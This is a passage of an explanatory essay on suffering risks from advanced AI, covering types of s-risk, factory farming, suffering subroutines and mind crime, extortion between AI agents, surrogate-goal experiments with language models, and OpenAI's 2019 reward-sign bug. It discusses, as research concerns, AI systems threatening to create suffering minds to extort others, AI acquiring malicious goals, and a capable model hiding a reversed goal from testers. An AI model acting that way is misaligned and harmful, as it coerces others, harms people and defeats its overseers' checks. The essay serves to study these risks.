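Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, uses the same term for AI systems with outward traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality and the ability to learn. Shiller thinks there could be hundreds of millions of these systems by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, many of them virtual friends, assistants and game characters. Shiller deliberately leaves open whether they would feel anything, so these numbers are not forecasts of how many could suffer.

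### Three types of s-risk

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts s-risks by how the suffering would come about:

- In an *incidental* s-risk, suffering is a by-product of something else that someone wants, such as cheap labour or scientific knowledge.
- In an *agential* s-risk, someone causes suffering on purpose, out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or to carry out a threat.
- In a *natural* s-risk, suffering arises without any powerful agent, as it does among wild animals that starve or fall ill.

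Baumann is least worried about natural s-risks, because there is no sign that life like Earth's is common in the universe. If people or AI systems spread wildlife to other planets, the animals' suffering would count as incidental rather than natural.

These types don't exactly match the distinction between malice and other motives. Someone who carries out a threat causes suffering on purpose, but may do it only to get something. Baumann's typology groups this instrumental harm with sadism.

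### Factory farming

People already cause suffering on an enormous scale as a side effect of other goals. They slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). That total leaves out fish, because the United Nations data record them only by weight.

Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) estimates that 74% of land livestock, about 23 billion animals at any one time, live on factory farms. Fish farms may hold another 111 billion. These global figures are uncertain, and estimates for fish range from 39 to 216 billion. For comparison, about 108 billion humans have ever lived.

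Very few of the people responsible want the animals to suffer. Farmers crowd them together because this is the cheapest way to produce meat, eggs and milk, and shoppers buy what is cheap. Most chickens on these farms live for less than two months, so each one suffers for a short time, but new chicks soon replace them.

Comparing factory farming with human cruelty requires a guess about how much the animals feel. The Soviet labour camps held roughly 2.5 million people at their peak. The 23 billion animals on factory farms suffer more in total than those prisoners did if a year on a farm involves more than about one 9,000th as much suffering as a year in a camp. That threshold is low enough that indifference may well have already caused more suffering than cruelty has, though someone who thinks that chickens feel almost nothing will deny that they reach it.

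Baumann does not count factory farming as an s-risk, because an s-risk would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude. Factory farming may also be easier to end than deliberate cruelty. Sotala and Gloor quote Ben West's view that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". If so, most shoppers would probably switch to meat grown from cells if it became cheaper than meat from animals, whereas a sadist would not give up cruelty for a cheaper, painless alternative.

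### What a superintelligence could cause or prevent

Sotala and Gloor describe three ways a superintelligence could cause suffering on a far larger scale than human cruelty has. One is by building huge numbers of worker programs that feel pain, called *suffering subroutines*. Pain evolved to guide behaviour, so it may be a simple way to do that. One psychological theory holds that unpleasant emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts escape, while pleasant ones encourage play and exploration that build skills and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient workers might therefore have more use for unpleasant emotions. However, the philosopher David Pearce has suggested that minds could run entirely on degrees of pleasure, with drops in pleasure guiding behaviour as pain does. If that is just as efficient, an AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to prefer pain.

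A superintelligence might also commit what Bostrom called *mind crime*. For example, it could study psychology by simulating people in so much detail that the simulations had experiences, putting them through distressing situations, and then deleting them. Simulating the history of life on Earth could repeat the suffering of animals.

The third possibility is a *flawed realization* of human values, in which an AI gets them mostly right but makes a serious mistake. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they thought the drugs might cause improper dreams. An AI that learned its values from history might give too much weight to ideas like that and too little to relieving pain.

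A superintelligence could also prevent suffering if it had good values and nobody could overpower it. Bostrom imagined an economy of copied human brains in which anxious workers were more productive than happy ones. Any company that treated its workers well would lose to its rivals, but a sufficiently powerful AI could forbid mistreatment everywhere. It could also stop people from creating minds in order to torture them.

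For an AI to let people cause more suffering than human cruelty already has, its instructions would have to allow it. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI whose makers tell it to give everyone alive a planet or a galaxy and never interfere with what they do there. If one person in a million used theirs for torture, there would be torture in about 8,000 of these planets or galaxies.

### Why malice matters more for suffering than for death

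An indifferent AI has a reason to take people's land and energy but not to torment them. If pain helped it control its workers, it would inflict only as much as the work required, and would stop if a painless design worked better. When a being is of no use to the AI, not creating it or letting it die usually takes the fewest resources.

Sadism and revenge are different because more suffering serves the goal better. A sadistic AI, or a sadistic person controlling one, would have a reason to increase all three factors at once and to develop technology for that purpose. Suppose ordinary computing causes one unit of suffering per unit of computing power as a by-product, while a system designed to cause suffering produces a thousand. A sadist with a thousandth of the world's computing power would then cause about as much suffering as everyone else combined.

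Althaus and Baumann are particularly concerned about malevolent people with access to technology such as whole brain emulation, which would copy a human brain into software. A cruel ruler could use it to copy the same victim any number of times. Davidson's comparison of human and AI takeovers is therefore incomplete if it considers only average outcomes, because a human takeover might be less likely to end in extinction but more likely to end in torture.

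The ruler would not have to be a sadist, either. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* points out that many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is necessary to deter or reform them. Under a permanent regime that could keep prisoners alive, that belief could lead to punishments that never end.

AI systems might also acquire malicious goals of their own. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that some kinds of training could reward a willingness to hurt others, or that systems could learn to imitate vengeful people from human text. Betley's hostile model makes the second possibility more plausible, although it showed no lasting goal of causing pain.

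Even so, malice might not cause most of the suffering. AIs with other goals might control nearly all the computing power, and nobody knows how intense a useful pain signal would be. If the most efficient worker turned out to be one in agony, an indifferent AI might build trillions of them. The argument that malice would make suffering worse is therefore much stronger for its intensity than for its total amount.

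### Threats between powerful agents

Threats are an important exception to the idea that only malice leads to extreme cruelty. Suppose system A wants resources from system B, which cares about people. A threatens to create millions of suffering minds unless B hands the resources over. They are worth 10 to A, carrying out the threat would cost it 1, and it thinks there is a 90% chance that B will give in. A's average gain is then

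*0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9*

so it makes the threat. But one time in ten B refuses, and if A carries out its threat, millions of minds suffer although neither system wanted them to. A also has a reason to threaten the worst thing it can, as long as this makes B more likely to give in. Competition for resources can therefore push intensity up in the way that sadism does.

Once B has refused, A gains nothing from creating the suffering, so B might not believe the threat. A can make the threat credible by binding itself in advance to carry it out. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments, which could help AI systems trust each other, may also make extortion easier. This is one reason most of the research described in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) is about conflict and cooperation between powerful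 AI systems.

Concern for suffering makes an AI a better target for threats to cause suffering. Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a simple fallback goal in case its main goal fails a safety check. But they warn that if the fallback goal were to reduce suffering, rival systems could create suffering to control the AI.

One proposed solution is a *surrogate goal*, which redirects threats towards something harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting what she wants. If the agent refuses her demand and she burns the money,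 Bob loses nothing.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving language models a surrogate goal, in 101 scenarios. A simple written instruction worked much less well than further training or a three-step procedure. In that procedure, the model checks whether a message contains a threat against the surrogate goal and translates any such threat into the ordinary threat it replaces. Then, in a separate conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals, it decides how to respond to the translated threat. This procedure had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

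The experiment tested only whether models treated the two kinds of threat alike. For surrogate goals to work, Alice also has to believe that Bob's agent cares about burnt money, and to prefer that threat. Someone who hates Bob would still choose the advertisements, so surrogate goals protect much less against malice than against extortion.

### The sign error at OpenAI

In 2019 a small programming mistake at OpenAI produced a model that did the opposite of what its developers wanted. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories in a positive and happy way. Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI then, were part of the team. The model's training score was

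*score = r − β × d*

where *r* is a prediction of how much people would like the text, *d* measures how far the model has drifted from its original way of writing, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for drifting. The penalty kept the text fluent.

A bug introduced by a code change reversed the sign of the whole score and, separately, the sign of the penalty. The penalty was therefore reversed twice and still worked. The model was now maximising −*r* − *β* × *d*, so it learned to write fluent text that people would hate. If only the whole score had been reversed, to −*r* + *β* × *d*, the model would have scored higher by drifting and would usually have written gibberish. The team had told its human raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the beginning of the story. The researchers described the result as "not gibberish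 but maximally bad output". They were asleep during the training and discovered the problem after it had finished.

Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI with a randomly wrong goal would probably be indifferent to it. But an AI that has learned in detail what people value also has the information to work out what would be worst for them, and a small error could make it pursue that instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this kind of failure a *near miss*. Partial progress in alignment could make near misses more likely, even while making other failures less likely. Yudkowsky has proposed never giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that reversing its goal would not lead it to anything worse than death.

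The accident harmed nobody, and the low ratings measured what people disliked, not suffering. Anyone testing a modern model would probably notice a reversed goal immediately, unless the model was capable enough to hide it. So the case is good evidence that such an error can happen, but weak evidence that it could persist until a system was powerful.

Nobody at OpenAI wanted a harmful model. If the same sign error gave a superintelligence the goal of making people suffer, the system would be malicious in the sense used here, even if it felt no hatred and its developers meant no harm. The most intense suffering may therefore still require a goal of causing harm, but that goal could arise by accident.

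Bostrom has suggested that an AI could cause vast suffering by mistake. If it tried to create as many happy minds as possible but had a wrong idea of what happiness is, it could fill the universe with miserable minds. This would require no malice, and the AI would have no reason to stop, because it would be succeeding by its own measure.

### Objections

Many people find s-risks too speculative to worry about. Nobody has seen one happen, and most intelligent agents have better uses for their resources than causing pain. Even the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction. If a tiny probability of an enormous harm were enough to deserve attention, anyone could get attention by inventing a large enough harm.

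The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* replies that the probability is not necessarily tiny, because suffering could arise in many independent ways, most of which have smaller precedents in history. Ten independent routes with a 0.1% chance each would have a combined chance of about 1%. But the routes are not fully independent, because suffering subroutines, mind crime and tortured copies would all be impossible if digital minds couldn't suffer. The 0.1% is also invented, and the Center for Reducing Suffering accepts that nobody can calculate the real figure. The argument is a good reason not to treat the risk as zero, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

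People who agree on the probabilities could still disagree about what to do. A future might contain 100 billion happy lives and one billion miserable ones. If each happy life counts as +1 and each miserable one as −1, that future is worth +99 billion, far better than extinction at 0. If each miserable life counts as −200 instead, it is worth −100 billion, and extinction would be better. Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering equally, would accept the first calculation. People with suffering-focused views might prefer the second, or deny that happiness can ever compensate for torture.

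Almost every moral view agrees that severe suffering is bad, so even someone unsure which view is right has a reason to reduce s-risks. The same uncertainty can favour preventing extinction first, since the survivors would have time to think about ethics. Sotala and Gloor suggest looking for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other, such as preventing an arms race between AI developers. That seems sensible, and people could start without first settling the ethics.

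### What evidence could change people's minds

Some of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could investigate. Sceptics should worry more if AI models repeatedly chose to hurt someone even when doing so took effort and brought no reward, or if AI agents in bargaining experiments often carried out threats that left them worse off. They should worry even more if a well-supported theory of consciousness implied that existing systems could suffer. People who worry about s-risks should worry less if a well-supported theory ruled out suffering in computers, or if agents from different developers reliably reached agreements without threats.

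How much malice matters depends partly on whether pain helps AI systems learn. If experiments showed that systems learn just as well without anything resembling intense pain, an indifferent AI would have little reason to create it, and sadism, revenge and threats would be the main dangers. If intense negative signals made systems learn much faster, and there was good reason to think those signals felt bad, ordinary commercial competition could produce extreme suffering without malice. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to tell whether such signals feel like anything.
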